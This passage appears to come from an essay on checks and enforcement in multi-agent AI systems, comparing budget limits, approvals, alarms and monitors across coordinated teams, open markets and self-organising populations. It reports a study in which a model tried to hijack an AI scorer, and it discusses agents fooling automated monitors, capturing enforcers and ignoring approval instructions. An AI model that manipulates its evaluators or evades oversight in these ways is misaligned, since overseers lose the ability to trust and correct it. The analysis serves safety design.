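Every check on this list needs someone to run it, and whoever does gains influence. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) calls this a fundamental tension. Powerful people or the agents themselves could capture the enforcement system, then disable it or use it as a weapon. The paper asks for several independent overseers but does not explain how to keep them honest.

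Automated enforcers are a particular target for manipulation. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on documents that described how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. The model tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another AI, but never when told that the scorers were human. Under the plan in *Virtual Agent Economies*, automated systems would watch the market, place temporary holds and pass only the hardest cases to people. An agent that fooled these systems might never come to a person's attention.

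An enforcer is less dangerous if it can refuse or pause actions but cannot assign work or spend money. Requiring two people to approve any change to its rules also helps, as do public records that let outsiders recalculate its decisions. Secret alarm thresholds conflict with this outside checking, because agents and their owners cannot verify a rule they aren't allowed to see. As a compromise, designers could show the thresholds to independent auditors immediately and to everyone else later.

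None of these checks works if enough of the system has failed. Ruan and Zhang state that their design has no defence left if most agents are hostile and the people who judge disputes are also compromised. The case for checks still holds, because without any enforcer, power stays with whichever agents happen to gain it. But a complicated check can create a more dangerous centre of power than the one it was meant to control.

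### Different checks for different arrangements

The table shows what these arguments imply for each of the three basic arrangements. The entries are inferences from the evidence above, since nobody has directly compared the checks in all three.

| Check | Team with a coordinator | Open market | Self-organising population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget limits | Easy to enforce | Need proof of who the principals are | Easy with one owner, otherwise as in a market |
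| Rotation | Rarely worth the handovers | Possible only for market officials | Hard to enforce |
| Separate approval | Best value | Useful for large payments and rule changes | Useful for actions outside the group |
| Random exposure | Little use | Good for testing new sellers | Useful, especially with hidden popularity counts |
| Alarms | Simple, from the coordinator's log | Possible if one platform sees all trades | Hardest, because influence runs through messages |
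| Appointment by people | Usually in place already | Possible only for market officials | Possible for permissions, not for persuasion |

In a coordinated team, concentration of influence is deliberate, and one organisation usually controls every agent. Designers gain most by limiting what the coordinator can do without approval. They should enforce the limit in software, because a coordinator can ignore an instruction to wait for approval. Spreading authority evenly among the workers would take more resources and make the team's work harder to follow.

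In an open market, by contrast, no one has appointed a leader, so the danger is that some principals gradually gain a large share of the money, the data or the best places in the listings. Limits, taxes and alarms could all help, but only if the market counts principals rather than agents. The operator deserves as much scrutiny as the traders because it controls the ranking, so someone else should be able to check how it ranks sellers.

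Which checks are practical for a self-organising population depends mostly on who controls the machines. If one company runs all the agents, as OpenAI did, it can give them equal budgets, require a person's permission for risky actions and shut everything down. It could also easily hide popularity counts wherever the agents don't need them. If the agents belong to thousands of people and run on their own computers, no one can impose most of these checks on all of them. Each owner can still limit their own agent's spending, refuse orders that lack a valid permission and keep a way to switch it off.
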